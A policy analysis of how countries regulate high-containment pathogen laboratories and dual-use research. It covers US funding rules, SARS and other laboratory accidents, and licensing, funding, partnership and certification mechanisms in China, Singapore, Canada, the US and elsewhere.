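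In May 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a single dual-use policy to unify this system, effective 6 May 2025. The day before that date, President Donald Trump signed an executive order to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. In January NIH (2025) had published its plan for applying the policy, and it rescinded the plan on 7 May. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes NIH and conducts or funds most of the research concerned, told GAO that it had not implemented the 2024 policy and was following the older ones together with the order. A country that copied the 2024 policy when it was issued would therefore have adopted rules that the main American funder did not implement.

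The order also called for an immediate halt to "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a pathogen more dangerous by giving it new properties. According to a University of Maine notice to researchers, in June 2025 NIH ended funding for such work in "countries of concern" and in foreign countries without adequate oversight, and suspended it elsewhere until a new policy was ready.

That policy was due in early September 2025. Later that month, Reason (2025) reported that the deadline had passed without a policy and that there were signs NIH was still funding risky research on viruses. The White House approved *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

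The new policy bans federal funding for work that earlier policies would have sent for review. The ban covers research that could seriously harm society and that either is meant to produce one of seven outcomes or has a substantial risk of doing so. These outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it resist drugs or evade vaccines, changing which species it infects and recreating an extinct pathogen.

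Research that might meet this definition goes through several stages:

1. The scientist assesses the project before applying for money and declares in writing whether it could produce one of the outcomes.
2. If it could, the scientist and a committee at the institution weigh its risks and benefits.
3. If an agency is considering the project for funding, they prepare a fuller assessment and a plan for changing the experiments so that they stay outside the ban.
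4. A single independent review body, serving all federal agencies, makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.

The review body may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project raises no such concern. Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose their funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years.

The policy now applies to any biological agent, not just the 15 on the old list. This covers dangerous pathogens that nobody had listed, but it leaves more to judgement. A project has the "potential" to produce a banned outcome if experts would expect this with "a non-trivial likelihood", which the policy does not quantify.

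Scientists disagree about the resulting policy. ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, says it replaces several complex and subjective standards with a single, clear one. But SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear that vague wording will make the rules harder to understand. One of these supporters, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, warns in 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news article, that the policy could turn out either too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to discourage infectious-disease research in general.

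The policy bans federal funding for creating mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life, which could in theory threaten all living things. Here the rule came before the capability, so the United States has a negative safety lag, at least for federally funded work.

The policy's main limit is that its prohibitions cover only federally funded research. Institutions that receive federal money for life-science research must report privately funded work of this kind every year, but they may still do it. The policy strongly encourages companies with no federal funding to follow similar procedures but does not require it, and warns that not following them may count against a company that later seeks federal money. It also does not restrict most purely computational research, even when scientists use software to design new biological agents.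 The policy says that a complete ban would need legislation. The United States would therefore still miss the four points for a dual-use law on the 2023 scorecard.

Much of the system also depended on later steps. One section of the policy gave agencies until mid-November 2026 to issue detailed guidance, while another gave them until mid-January 2027. Institutions also had until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) explains that research already flagged as potentially dangerous stays paused until NIH has set its own requirements. 虎嗅网 reports that 40 projects were suspended in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

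American biosafety rules have a gap similar to Japan's. The NIH guidelines bind institutions that receive NIH funding but cover only work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. NIH's August 2026 draft policy would extend them to other biological hazards, including unmodified microbes that cause human disease. Institutions would have to report every incident in a BSL-3 or BSL-4 laboratory, including potential exposures, according to a comparison of the old and new rules by NIH (2026). Public comment closed on 19 October 2026. The new rules would still be a condition of NIH funding, not a law for every laboratory.

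## What did laboratory accidents change?

Singapore and China both adopted national rules for high-containment laboratories after researchers there caught SARS at work. These accidents happened at lower levels of containment, and neither country had a BSL-4 laboratory yet, so both had biosafety laws years before they might need them for the highest level. Britain and the United States had serious accidents despite their much longer experience with dangerous pathogens.

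### Three SARS accidents in eight months

The SARS epidemic ended in mid-2003, but many laboratories kept samples of the virus. In September a 27-year-old doctoral student in Singapore developed the disease. *The Review Panel On New SARS Case And Biosafety* (Singapore Ministry of Health, 2003) reports an 11-member expert panel's conclusion that he had most likely caught SARS at the Environmental Health Institute, where poor procedures had let the virus contaminate samples of West Nile virus.

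The institute mainly studied diseases that insects spread, such as dengue, so it had experience with viruses but not with SARS. It had agreed during the epidemic to grow live SARS virus for researchers developing diagnostic tests, according to the *ENV/NEA Statement On Report Of The Review Panel* (2003) from Singapore's Ministry of the Environment and National Environment Agency.

The student infected nobody else. The panel found that buildings and practices varied widely among Singapore's three BSL-3 laboratories, and it recommended a national law, certification, regular audits and better training. The institute suspended its BSL-3 work. The accident also led WHO to announce, in *SARS case in Singapore linked to accidental laboratory contamination* (2003), a review of its own advice on handling the virus. New guidelines followed on 18 December.

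The day before, Taiwan had confirmed another case, this time from a BSL-4 laboratory at a military institute in Taipei. Enemark's *Preventing Accidental Disease Outbreaks* reports that a researcher testing drugs against SARS noticed a spill of liquid waste in a chamber attached to his sealed cabinet. He couldn't reach it with the cabinet's gloves, so he sprayed the chamber with alcohol, waited ten minutes and opened it to finish cleaning. He flew to Singapore for a conference the next day and developed a fever after returning. Ninety of his contacts went into quarantine, but none caught the disease.

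Taiwan closed all its laboratories researching SARS (VOA, *Health Officials on Alert After SAR Case Reported in Taiwan*, 2003). Enemark describes new laws in China and Singapore after their laboratory accidents but describes none in Taiwan.

The Beijing accident was the only one of the three to start an outbreak. In early 2004 four people at the National Institute of Virology caught SARS, all of whom worked in an ordinary laboratory that specialised in diarrhoea viruses. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2006), in *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*, explain that staff there experimented with SARS virus that the institute's BSL-3 laboratory had supposedly killed. The BSL-3 laboratory had put the virus in a mixture of detergents on ice for half an hour, and nobody had tested whether this method worked.

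A student who fell ill in March infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected five more people. Two of the 11 people infected were laboratory workers who had been ill in February, but investigators discovered their infections only later, through antibody tests. Health authorities quarantined 862 contacts in Beijing and Anhui, the student's home province.

WHO considered the untested virus the most likely cause of the Beijing infections but did not rule out others, according to its statement in Infection Control Today's *Investigation into China's Recent SARS Outbreak Yields Important Lessons* (2004). The infections came to light in 2004, and the ordinary laboratory was the likely source. Garbuglia and colleagues mistakenly date all the SARS escapes to 2003 and place the Beijing infections in a BSL-3 laboratory.

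The first Beijing infections came less than two months after WHO issued new guidelines that strongly recommended BSL-3 for work with live SARS virus. The Beijing staff thought their virus was dead. WHO later advised researchers to rigorously test any new method of killing a virus and to handle the treated virus at BSL-2 or above.

### Singapore's 2005 law

Singapore passed its Biological Agents and Toxins Act in October 2005, about two years after the panel recommended legislation. According to the Ministry of Health's *Biological Agents and Toxins Act 2005*, the Act took effect on 3 January 2006, almost 28 months after doctors confirmed the student's infection.

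In *The Biological Agents And Toxins Act Second Reading Speech*, Sadasivan (2005), the minister of state for health who introduced the bill, cited the SARS infections in all three places. But he began with the 2001 anthrax attack in the United States, and he also expected more laboratories to take up research on dangerous pathogens. The student's infection was therefore one of several reasons for the law.

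The Act requires laboratories that handle the more dangerous agents to be checked every year by outside certifiers approved by the health ministry. Each operator must appoint a biosafety committee and coordinator, train staff and keep an inventory. The ministry can close a laboratory immediately if it suspects a lapse. The Act exempts routine diagnostic testing of patients' samples so that the new rules do not delay medical care.

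### China's 2004 regulations

China acted faster, issuing the *Regulations on the Biosafety Management of Pathogenic Microorganism Laboratories* on 12 November 2004, less than seven months after its government reported the Beijing outbreak on 22 April. Many of the regulations' 72 articles address something that had gone wrong in Beijing.

| Failure in Beijing | Requirement in the regulations |
|---|---|
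| Staff relied on an untested method to kill the virus | A national expert committee must approve new methods for work with highly pathogenic microbes |
| Staff used the virus in an ordinary laboratory | BSL-1 and BSL-2 laboratories may not experiment with highly pathogenic microbes |
| Specialists in diarrhoea viruses worked with SARS | Staff must pass a test of their safety knowledge and practical skills before starting work |
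| Doctors took about four weeks to diagnose the student | Someone from the laboratory must accompany a sick worker to hospital, and the worker must tell doctors which pathogens they have handled |
| Two infections in February went unnoticed | Laboratories must monitor staff health, investigate suspected infections and report confirmed ones within two hours |

Other articles address much more than the Beijing accident. Anyone building a BSL-3 or BSL-4 laboratory needs approval from the science ministry and an environmental assessment. The finished laboratory must obtain national accreditation, which lasts five years. Under the original text, it also needed a certificate from the health or veterinary ministry to work with highly pathogenic microbes, and separate permission for each type. At least two people must be present during such work. Only one highly pathogenic microbe may be used at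 a time in each sealed area, a precaution against the kind of contamination that happened in Singapore.

The regulations also introduced penalties, from warnings to dismissal and criminal prosecution, for laboratory managers, accreditation bodies and officials who fail to inspect. *Chinese Biosafety Laws and Regulations* (Hu, Xiang and colleagues, 2014) notes that China's general laboratory standard of 2002 contained no penalties. But military laboratories remained under the supervision of the army's own health department.

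China Daily's *Regulations passed to prevent virus spread* (2004) says the cabinet acted in response to the Beijing infections. By then the director and deputy director of China's disease-control centre had resigned, and the institute's head had lost his post. But Hu and colleagues trace the reforms to the original SARS epidemic, and China had issued a mandatory national standard for laboratory biosafety, which closely followed WHO's manual, on 5 April, 17 days before it reported the Beijing outbreak. The accident probably sped up a reform that had already begun and gave it stronger legal force.

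Putting the regulations into practice took longer. Existing laboratories had six months to comply, and the first national accreditation went to a BSL-3 animal laboratory at Wuhan University in 2005, according to *Global Safety and Health* (2025), a history of high-containment laboratories. But the Ministry of Health did not issue its detailed procedure for approving laboratories and experiments until August 2006, 21 months after the regulations.

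China's safety lag depends on the type of laboratory. Its first BSL-3 laboratory dates from 1987, about 17 years before the national regulations. But the regulations came ten years before construction of the Wuhan BSL-4 laboratory finished in 2014.

### Why Lanzhou still happened

In 2019, 15 years after the regulations, a release of *Brucella* bacteria in the Chinese city of Lanzhou infected far more people than all three SARS accidents combined. *Brucella* causes brucellosis, which people usually catch from livestock. Garbuglia and colleagues report that expired disinfectant allowed the bacteria to escape into the air. By 30 November 2020 the city's health commission had reported 10,528 cases.

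One possible explanation is that China's main laboratory regulations, issued in 2004, did not clearly cover the source. Garbuglia and colleagues place the release at the Lanzhou Veterinary Research Institute, but Chinese officials traced it to a nearby factory that made animal vaccines. The regulations define laboratory work as research, teaching, testing, diagnosis "and other activities". Manufacturing is not on the list, although officials could argue that the last phrase includes it. The regulations may therefore have covered the institute but not the factory.

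The method of inspection was another weakness. Under the regulations, local inspectors are supposed to rely mainly on a laboratory's records and reports. A record that staff used disinfectant every day might not show that the disinfectant had expired. For many breaches, the first penalty is a warning and a deadline to correct the problem. Managers generally face dismissal only if they miss the deadline or the breach has serious consequences, such as spreading disease.

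China had also removed a check the year before, when a 2018 amendment abolished the separate certificate that BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories had needed for work with highly pathogenic microbes. *Global Safety and Health* describes the 2016 and 2018 revisions as an effort to improve enforcement and safety. The laboratories still needed accreditation and permission for their experiments, so the change probably does not explain Lanzhou, but it shows that revising a law does not always make it stricter.

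China's legislature adopted the Biosecurity Law on 17 October 2020, while officials in Lanzhou were still counting cases, and the law took effect on 15 April 2021. It treats biosecurity as part of national security and covers epidemics, biotechnology, genetic resources, invasive species, drug-resistant microbes and bioterrorism as well as laboratories. The law was probably not a response to Lanzhou, because its scope is so wide and COVID-19 was a more obvious motive.

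The law mostly keeps the existing approach to laboratories. China Justice Observer lists common national standards, classes of pathogen and graded levels of laboratory, all of which were already in the 2004 regulations. China amended both the law and the regulations in 2024. In November 2025 Shandong's health commission issued a guide to on-site checks, which might catch an expired bottle that an inspector reading records would miss. The guide covers only that province's BSL-1 and BSL-2 laboratories, the two lowest levels.

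### Accidents at experienced institutions

After smallpox virus escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham and killed someone in 1978, Britain changed its oversight, establishing an expert committee on dangerous pathogens the following year. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from Pirbright, a site in southern England with several high-containment laboratories, and spread to nearby farms.

The escaped strain dated from 1967 and no longer circulated in the wild, but vaccine makers still used it. Manuel wrote in 2008 that officials suspected that contaminated waste water had leaked into the soil and that vehicles had carried infected mud off the site. Garbuglia and colleagues attribute the leak to a damaged pipe, which better laboratory training would not have fixed.

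At the end of 2007 an official review recommended a single regulator for human and animal pathogens, and the government issued a new order on animal pathogens in 2008. In the United States, a 2007 GAO report cited the accident and two American incidents as evidence that high-containment laboratories needed better reporting, design and maintenance.

In June 2007, lightning cut both the main and backup power to the CDC's BSL-4 building in Atlanta. This shut down the system that keeps air flowing inwards, but the building contained no live pathogens at the time.

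The CDC's failures in 2014 were more serious. Staff did not properly inactivate anthrax bacteria. A BSL-3 influenza laboratory also contaminated a mild flu strain with the dangerous H5N1 strain and sent it to another government laboratory, which discovered the mistake. Garbuglia and colleagues also list old vials, some containing smallpox virus, found that year in an unsecured storeroom on the NIH campus, but the storeroom belonged to the Food and Drug Administration, not the CDC.

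The two CDC errors resemble accidents a decade earlier in Beijing, where staff relied on an untested method to kill a virus, and in Singapore, where they let one virus contaminate samples of another. WHO had published the findings on both accidents, and the CDC had sent an expert to join the Singapore investigation. After the Taipei case, CDC (2003) had reminded other laboratories to follow the recommended precautions for SARS, but its own staff still made similar mistakes with other pathogens. American rules for the most dangerous listed pathogens did not include specific requirements on inactivation until 2017.

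### How far the lessons travelled

After the SARS accidents, WHO tried to improve laboratory safety in every country. In *China's latest SARS outbreak has been contained, but biosafety concerns remain* (2004), WHO urged all member states to review safety at laboratories working with the virus. Two months later it recommended national biosafety laws, independent advisory bodies, accreditation and health checks for laboratory staff. It also wanted fewer laboratories to keep the virus.

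None of this advice was binding, and most of Asia was slow to act on it. Garbuglia and colleagues report that in 2008 only two of the 11 Asian countries with BSL-3 laboratories had general biosafety regulations backed by written laboratory policies. Enemark cites a 2006 survey of 300 scientists in 16 Asian countries, in which nearly two-thirds of those studying SARS, bird flu or Japanese encephalitis worked at BSL-2, although these viruses called for BSL-3.

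A country's long experience with high-containment work did not guarantee that its laboratories took basic precautions. Japan opened a BSL-4 laboratory in 1981, and in the same year its national infectious-disease institute adopted safety regulations that other institutions used as a model. Yet a 2005 government survey found that 58 of the 114 facilities holding anthrax or multidrug-resistant tuberculosis had no manual for handling them.

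An accident therefore seems to produce law mainly in the country where it happens. Singapore's minister cited foreign accidents, but Singapore had also had its own. WHO could revise its guidelines little more than three months after the Singapore infection because no parliament had to approve them, but for the same reason it could not compel anyone to follow them.

### What accident counts leave out

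Garbuglia and colleagues cite a study that found 309 laboratory incidents worldwide between 2000 and 2021, eight of them fatal. The incidents involved 51 pathogens and included staff infections and escapes from laboratories. The study attributed 69.3 per cent of the incidents to procedural errors by staff. Three-quarters of the escapes involved pathogens in the second-highest of four risk groups, and about 7 per cent involved the highest group, which includes Ebola.

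The total averages 14 incidents a year worldwide, which is far too low to be complete. Garbuglia and colleagues also cite an estimate of about 2.5 incidents a week at BSL-2 in academic settings, or 130 a year. Most of these may have been minor and infected nobody, but the difference suggests that worldwide counts include few of the incidents that occur.

Many countries do not require laboratories to report accidents and do not penalise them for concealing accidents. Accidents can also go unreported where the law requires a report. In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis from bacteria that she was neither trained nor authorised to handle. Doctors confirmed the disease 62 days after her exposure, but the university did not report it to the CDC, although the law required it to.

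Sometimes infections go undetected even by the laboratory where they occur. Two of the four laboratory infections in Beijing might never have been discovered if the other two had not started an outbreak. Asking laboratories can uncover more cases. In 1949 two American researchers sent questionnaires to about 5,000 laboratories and identified 1,342 infections, 39 of them fatal.

A country that reports more of its laboratory accidents can look more dangerous than one that reports fewer. If two countries each have ten accidents, and one records eight while the other records one, the first appears to have eight times as many. Similarly, when a country introduces a reporting requirement, its recorded total can rise even while its laboratories become safer.

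Missing reports also distort the recorded share of each cause. A worker who spills a sample knows it, but a cracked drain may leak for months unnoticed. If equipment failures are harder to detect, the true share of procedural errors is below 69.3 per cent. Classifying an accident as a procedural error can also hide other causes. The Taipei researcher broke procedure by opening the chamber because the cabinet's gloves could not reach the spill. In Beijing, staff followed their institute's method for killing the virus, but the method was faulty.

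### Do newcomers have more accidents?

The accidents only partly support the idea that countries new to high-containment work will have more of them. That expectation seems reasonable, and Enemark warned that biosafety in East Asia was falling dangerously behind the growth of biotechnology. But accidents also happened at the CDC, which had run one of the first two American BSL-4 laboratories, and at Pirbright, in a country that had been changing its laboratory oversight since the 1970s. The Taipei researcher was working in the highest category of laboratory.

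Experience with the particular task may matter more than a country's or institution's history. Singapore's institute had worked with dengue and West Nile virus but had only recently begun growing SARS virus. The infected staff in Beijing belonged to a large national institute but worked in a laboratory for diarrhoea viruses. Three of the people infected in these two accidents were students. An established institution can therefore be a newcomer when it takes on an unfamiliar pathogen or gives the work to inexperienced staff.

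Direct measurements of individual skill support the same conclusion. In experiments that used fluorescent liquid to reveal mistakes, people made between one and 26 errors per 1,000 pipetting steps (transfers of small amounts of liquid), and the rate varied with experience. In a survey that Garbuglia and colleagues cite, 69 per cent of laboratory workers answered questions about ventilation correctly, compared with about 43 per cent of students.

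The pipetting experiments counted both errors and opportunities to make them. No comparable figure exists for laboratories in different countries, and accident totals alone can mislead. If a new laboratory has two accidents in 100,000 hours of work and an old one has six in 600,000, the old laboratory has had three times as many accidents but at half the rate.

Governments could collect the missing data on hours worked. China already requires laboratories working with highly pathogenic microbes to report on their training and operations every six months. If such reports included hours worked with each class of pathogen, and governments published the reports alongside complete accident records, researchers could directly compare accident rates at new and established laboratories.

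## Which mechanisms brought later laboratories up to standard?

An accident can push a government to pass a law, but a law alone does not change what laboratories do. Several mechanisms are meant to do that: licensing and inspection, conditions on research money, help from foreign partners, and voluntary standards and networks. We can compare them by asking three questions.

1. Did laboratories change their practice after the mechanism arrived?
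2. Did it change laboratories that were not already willing?
3. Did the change last once money or attention moved on?

The second question matters because careful laboratories are more likely to join a safety network, so its members may have fewer accidents than other laboratories even if the network achieves nothing. The third matters because a laboratory may operate for decades, much longer than most grants or periods of public alarm last.

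### How American licensing works

The US Select Agent Regulations cover listed pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or crops. The CDC and the Department of Agriculture jointly enforce them through the Federal Select Agent Program, whose annual report for 2024 describes the main steps.

1. An institution applies for registration and lists the agents it wants, the rooms it will use, the people who will have access and the work they will do. Inspectors visit before the programme issues a certificate, which typically lasts no more than three years. The institution also needs approval for later changes, such as adding an agent or an experiment.
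2. The FBI checks official records for anything that legally bars a person from access, such as being in the country unlawfully. Clearance lasts three years. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had it, and the programme had refused 18 people during the year.
3. Inspectors return to check compliance. They carried out 196 inspections in 2024, and 230 institutions held registrations at the end of that year.
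4. The institution reports any theft, loss or release, which includes the exposure of a worker inside the laboratory. In 2024 the programme received reports of 273 releases, nine losses and no thefts. None of the releases made anyone ill.
5. An institution that breaks the rules faces a range of sanctions. It normally has 30 days to correct a pattern of failures or can follow a longer, supervised plan, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*. In urgent cases the programme can halt work with one agent, by one scientist or in one area. It can also suspend or revoke the whole registration, refer the institution for fines and alert the FBI to possible crimes.

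### Has American licensing worked?

The duty to report has greatly increased what officials know about accidents. The programme received 282 reports in 2024, whereas the worldwide study of laboratory incidents found only 309 in 22 years. The totals are not directly comparable, because the worldwide study counted infections and escapes, while the American reports include exposures that infected nobody. The American reports also make it possible to calculate a rate, which was about 31 releases per 1,000 people with clearance.

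The programme also points out that no laboratory worker has died from work with these agents in a regulated laboratory since 2003, and that no member of the public is known to have fallen ill. This is weaker evidence, because deaths would be rare anyway and because it leaves out workers who fell ill and survived, such as the one who caught brucellosis at Texas A&M University in 2006.

Licensing reaches some laboratories and people that would not have complied voluntarily. All 18 people refused clearance in 2024 had applied for access. The programme has also suspended a registration, according to a March 2021 letter in Judicial Watch's *Records Reveal Safety Lapses Violations at US Labs*. However, the FBI's check would not detect someone with a clean record who intended harm.

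Severe penalties are uncommon. In 2024 the programme suspended or revoked no registrations, referred one institution for possible penalties and notified the FBI of 14 matters. This could mean that most laboratories comply or that enforcement is lenient. *Select Agent Program*, an online encyclopaedia article, cites testimony that government investigators had received 68 referrals since 2002 and found violations in 30, but that no federal agency had paid a fine. Five of the eight registered institutions with BSL-4 laboratories are federal, so the threat of a fine may be weakest for the laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens.

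The system also misses laboratories that do not register. Officials have learned of listed agents in unregistered facilities at least 100 times since 2003, according to *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*. A proposal in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal, would have required laboratories to report such discoveries and would have introduced new checks on BSL-3 facilities. The final rule, published there that December, updated only the list of agents and left the other changes for later. In 2008 the list omitted some pathogens that require BSL-3 or BSL-4, according to Manuel.

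The Federal Select Agent Program has lasted more than 20 years, well beyond the alarm over the 2001 anthrax letters. A lapse in federal funding tested it more directly in autumn 2025, limiting its work for 43 days. The programme had delivered every inspection report within its target of 30 working days in each of the previous three years. In 2025 it delivered 88 per cent on time, and the lapse caused 19 of the 20 delays. Inspectors found two problems that needed urgent action that year, and both institutions were told about them within eight working days.

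The number of inspections probably fell too. The programme issued 164 reports in 2025, seven of them on inspections from 2024, and had 12 left to issue at year's end. That suggests about 169 inspections in 2025 (164 − 7 + 12), 14 per cent fewer than in 2024. Inspections continued despite the lapse, but they depend on annual funding.

### Canada's broader law

Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act became law in 2009 and took full effect in December 2015. Earlier federal rules mainly covered imported pathogens, so a laboratory could avoid them by obtaining the same organism within Canada. The Act requires a licence for most work with human pathogens in the three higher risk groups, regardless of where the pathogens came from or who funds the research.

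A licensed laboratory must appoint a biological safety officer, report accidents and admit inspectors. Staff with access to the most dangerous agents need a security clearance. To get a research licence, an institution must explain how it will manage biological risks, including the risk that someone misuses the results. The Act covers many laboratories that could stay outside the American system because their pathogens are not on its short list.

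The Act probably explains why Canada came first in the King's College London rankings, though it doesn't explain all of Canada's high score. Canada led the United States by four points, the same number it earned for its law on dual-use research. Australia matched Canada on biosafety and biosecurity under different laws, so the Act is not the only way to score well in those fields.

There is also some evidence that the licence affects practice. The University of Saskatchewan, for example, cannot begin BSL-4 work in its new laboratory until the regulator allows it. Scores and licence conditions do not show whether Canadian laboratories have fewer accidents than before the Act.

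Frequent renewal alone does not make a licensing system strong. A licence's requirements, and whether anyone checks that they are met, seem to matter more. Garbuglia and colleagues report that Canada and the Philippines renew high-containment licences every year and Australia every three years, while England and Germany grant permanent ones. Yet Germany scored 19 out of 20 for biosafety law and the Philippines seven.

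### Conditions on research money

A funder can impose rules without a new law. If an institution receives any NIH money for research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, it must follow the NIH guidelines on genetic engineering in all its research of that kind, as GAO explains. A single grant can therefore bring a university's privately funded experiments under the same rules.

The guidelines don't cover institutions that receive no NIH funding. Of the 181 institutions registered to work with select agents at BSL-3 in 2024, 16 were companies and 65 belonged to state or local governments. Some of these may have NIH grants, but a company funded by investors or a state laboratory that only diagnoses disease may not. The gap is smaller at maximum containment, because none of the eight institutions with BSL-4 laboratories is a company.

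Funders can change the behaviour of unwilling scientists by attaching conditions to grants. When NIH suspended about 40 projects in 2025 over concerns about dangerous research, scientists who depended on the grants had little choice. But the effect may end when a laboratory finds other funding, and the conditions have no effect if the funder does not apply its own policy, as with the American dual-use policy of 2024.

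### What foreign partners transferred

Foreign help has provided new host countries with buildings, equipment and some training, but much less reliably with biosafety rules. Garbuglia and colleagues report that 34 African countries have at least one BSL-3 laboratory and that 32 of them lack biosafety regulations, legislation or mandatory training. Foreign partners provided expertise for some of these laboratories. China, for example, helped Sierra Leone build its first permanent BSL-3 laboratory in 2015, during the Ebola epidemic.

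An agency of the US Defense Department began a partnership in Kazakhstan in 2010 that included building a laboratory for viruses in the two highest risk groups. The country still had no working BSL-4 laboratory in early 2023, but King's College London found that Kazakh law included all 12 practical biosafety measures on the scorecard, such as training, protective equipment and accident reporting.

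It is unclear how much of this came from the United States. Russia's law also included all 12 measures, so Russia and Kazakhstan may both have kept them from Soviet practice. Kazakh law did not require checks on whether staff were trustworthy, although such checks are central to the American system. If American partners tried to transfer that requirement, it had not become law in Kazakhstan by 2023.

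France helped build the Wuhan laboratory, but China supplied its own regulations and user training, so these did not depend entirely on France staying involved. This does not show how well staff followed them.

Canada's financial help in Kyrgyzstan produced fewer clear results. The laboratory's BSL-4 status is in doubt, because its builders may have aimed for a lower level or it may never have operated at BSL-4. Kyrgyzstan also did not adopt Canada's licensing practice. It grants permanent licences, while Canada renews its own every year.

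Among laboratories with foreign partners and weak national law, Gabon's has the longest record. Jean-Paul Gonzalez, who worked at the research centre in Franceville that houses it, described the centre at a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Biosecurity Challenges of the Global Expansion of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* (2012). The BSL-4 laboratory had electric fences and a permanent guard, and only three people knew the freezer code. The centre had published about 700 papers in 30 years. Gonzalez attributed the centre's record to fairly secure funding, partners at home and abroad, and political stability.

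Yet Gabon scored only 4 out of 48 on the 2023 scorecard. A well-supported laboratory can evidently adopt security measures that the law does not require. But a second laboratory in Gabon would not be legally required to adopt them, and the first could drop them if its funding or leadership changed.

Inadequate upkeep is a particular danger for donor-funded laboratories. The National Academies summary reports that Australia's animal-health laboratory employed 60 full-time engineers, cost A$6.8 million a year to maintain and run, and had just finished a A$25 million upgrade. Most BSL-4 laboratories are much smaller, but when a donor pays only for construction, the host must still pay the running costs every year. Garbuglia and colleagues warn that limited money and weak oversight can leave such facilities below minimum safety standards.

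### WHO evaluations and peer networks

WHO's laboratory manual has influenced practice mainly where governments have turned it into rules, as China did with its 2004 laboratory standard. A country can also ask WHO to send outside experts for a Joint External Evaluation, which reviews the country's ability to deal with health emergencies. The review covers laboratory biosafety and biosecurity.

Other groups bring together people who do the same job. The International Experts Group of Biosafety and Biosecurity Regulators (IEGBBR) lets officials from 11 countries compare methods. Through the Biosafety Level 4 Zoonotic Laboratory Network (BSL4ZNet), a dozen laboratories in five countries share knowledge and provide training. These laboratories made up roughly a quarter of the BSL-4 laboratories operating in early 2023. A WHO-linked network had 25 BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories in 18 countries by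 2012, but its main purpose was to respond to outbreaks.

King's College London recorded whether each of the 27 host countries took part in WHO evaluations, IEGBBR and similar biosafety initiatives. Seven took part in three initiatives, 14 in one or two, and six in none. Participation was again a poor guide to national law. The five countries with the lowest total scores all took part in one or two initiatives, while the six that took part in none scored between 11 and 18 out of 20 for biosafety.

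This does not prove that the initiatives fail, because a country with weak rules may ask for an evaluation in order to improve, and passing laws takes time. WHO evaluations may therefore reach countries that most need help, unlike a network of laboratories that are already well run. But they reach only governments that agree to take part, and nothing in the scorecards suggests that participation alone leads to stronger rules.

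### Why ISO 35001 certification is rare

The biorisk management standard ISO 35001, published in 2019, was the first of its kind. It sets out a process more than equipment. A laboratory must assess its risks, train staff, record incidents, find their causes and check that its corrections worked. A laboratory that wants a certificate must have an outside auditor examine the evidence.

Some of the requirements address failures that have caused accidents. For example, before introducing a new pathogen, a laboratory must review all its procedures and safety measures and give staff any extra training they need. That could have helped the Singapore institute when it started working with SARS virus. The standard also requires laboratories to prove that their methods for killing pathogens work, which the Beijing institute had not done.

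King's College London called the standard "low-hanging fruit" in 2023, because countries had already negotiated it and laboratories could adopt it fairly quickly. Three years later, Garbuglia and colleagues wrote that it was still not widely used in several European countries. Neither source gives the number of certified laboratories. King's College London suggested that countries declare each year whether their BSL-4 laboratories comply with the standard, which would supply those numbers.

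Governments do not usually require a certificate for a licence, so laboratories have little reason to pay for one. Some European countries also have no accredited body that can perform the audit. The standard itself does not fully cover the building's structure or specify which containment level a pathogen needs. For diagnosing Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever, a severe viral disease, Germany recommends BSL-4, the United States allows BSL-3 and Bulgaria recommends BSL-2.

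Laboratories can follow the standard without seeking a certificate, so counting certificates would understate its influence. Still, the laboratories most likely to volunteer for an audit are those that expect to pass. If governments made certification a condition of a licence, the standard would also reach laboratories that would rather avoid an audit.

### Do strict rules hold back research?

Scientists sometimes object that strict rules slow useful research or push it elsewhere. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress*, written by American laboratory staff in 2012, describes the delays. Medical and behavioural screening generally took one or two months, and sometimes longer. Federal background investigations took three months to two years. New staff then had to train under a mentor in the BSL-4 laboratory before they could work there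 independently.

Only some of these delays came from the Select Agent Regulations. Some government institutions required a top-secret clearance, which involved the most thorough investigation, while others required only the FBI records check. Containment itself also slowed the work. Entering a BSL-4 laboratory took at least 15 minutes and leaving took about 20, and researchers worked slowly in thick gloves and bulky suits.

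Some delays also prevent accidents. Staff had to test any new method of killing a virus in triplicate, and testing could take up to a month. The lack of such a test was the most likely cause of the Beijing SARS infections. The American paper describes the burdens of safety work but doesn't measure how many experiments or treatments were lost because of them, so it doesn't show whether the rules are too strict.

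Part of the problem may be how regulators apply the rules. Participants at the National Academies workshop complained that regulators found it easier to refuse a request than to understand the real risk. According to a CDC review, some laboratories complained that inspectors varied in skill and approach. Better training for inspectors could reduce both problems without weakening any rule.

There is little evidence that rules drive research away. Between 2015 and 2024, 105 institutions gave up their American select agent registrations, and the number of registered institutions generally fell. One application from 2019 was not approved until 2024. But none of this shows that research moved abroad. The three institutions that withdrew in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents. An institution that withdraws must destroy its agents or transfer them to another registered institution, so some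 of the work may have become concentrated in fewer places.

Differences between countries' rules give laboratories an incentive to move, because a laboratory that wanted to avoid BSL-4 costs could choose a country that allows the same work at a lower containment level. This is a reason for countries to agree on common standards, and an argument against one country making its rules much stricter than everyone else's.

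Public opposition has restricted some research more than regulation has, in some cases by stopping it. The workshop listed four laboratories that communities had prevented from operating at BSL-4: two in Japan, one in Canada and one in the United States. Japan's national infectious-disease institute built its laboratory in the early 1980s but had still not used it at that level by 2012. Australia's animal-health laboratory was built to work on foot-and-mouth disease, but opposition from farmers had kept the virus out.

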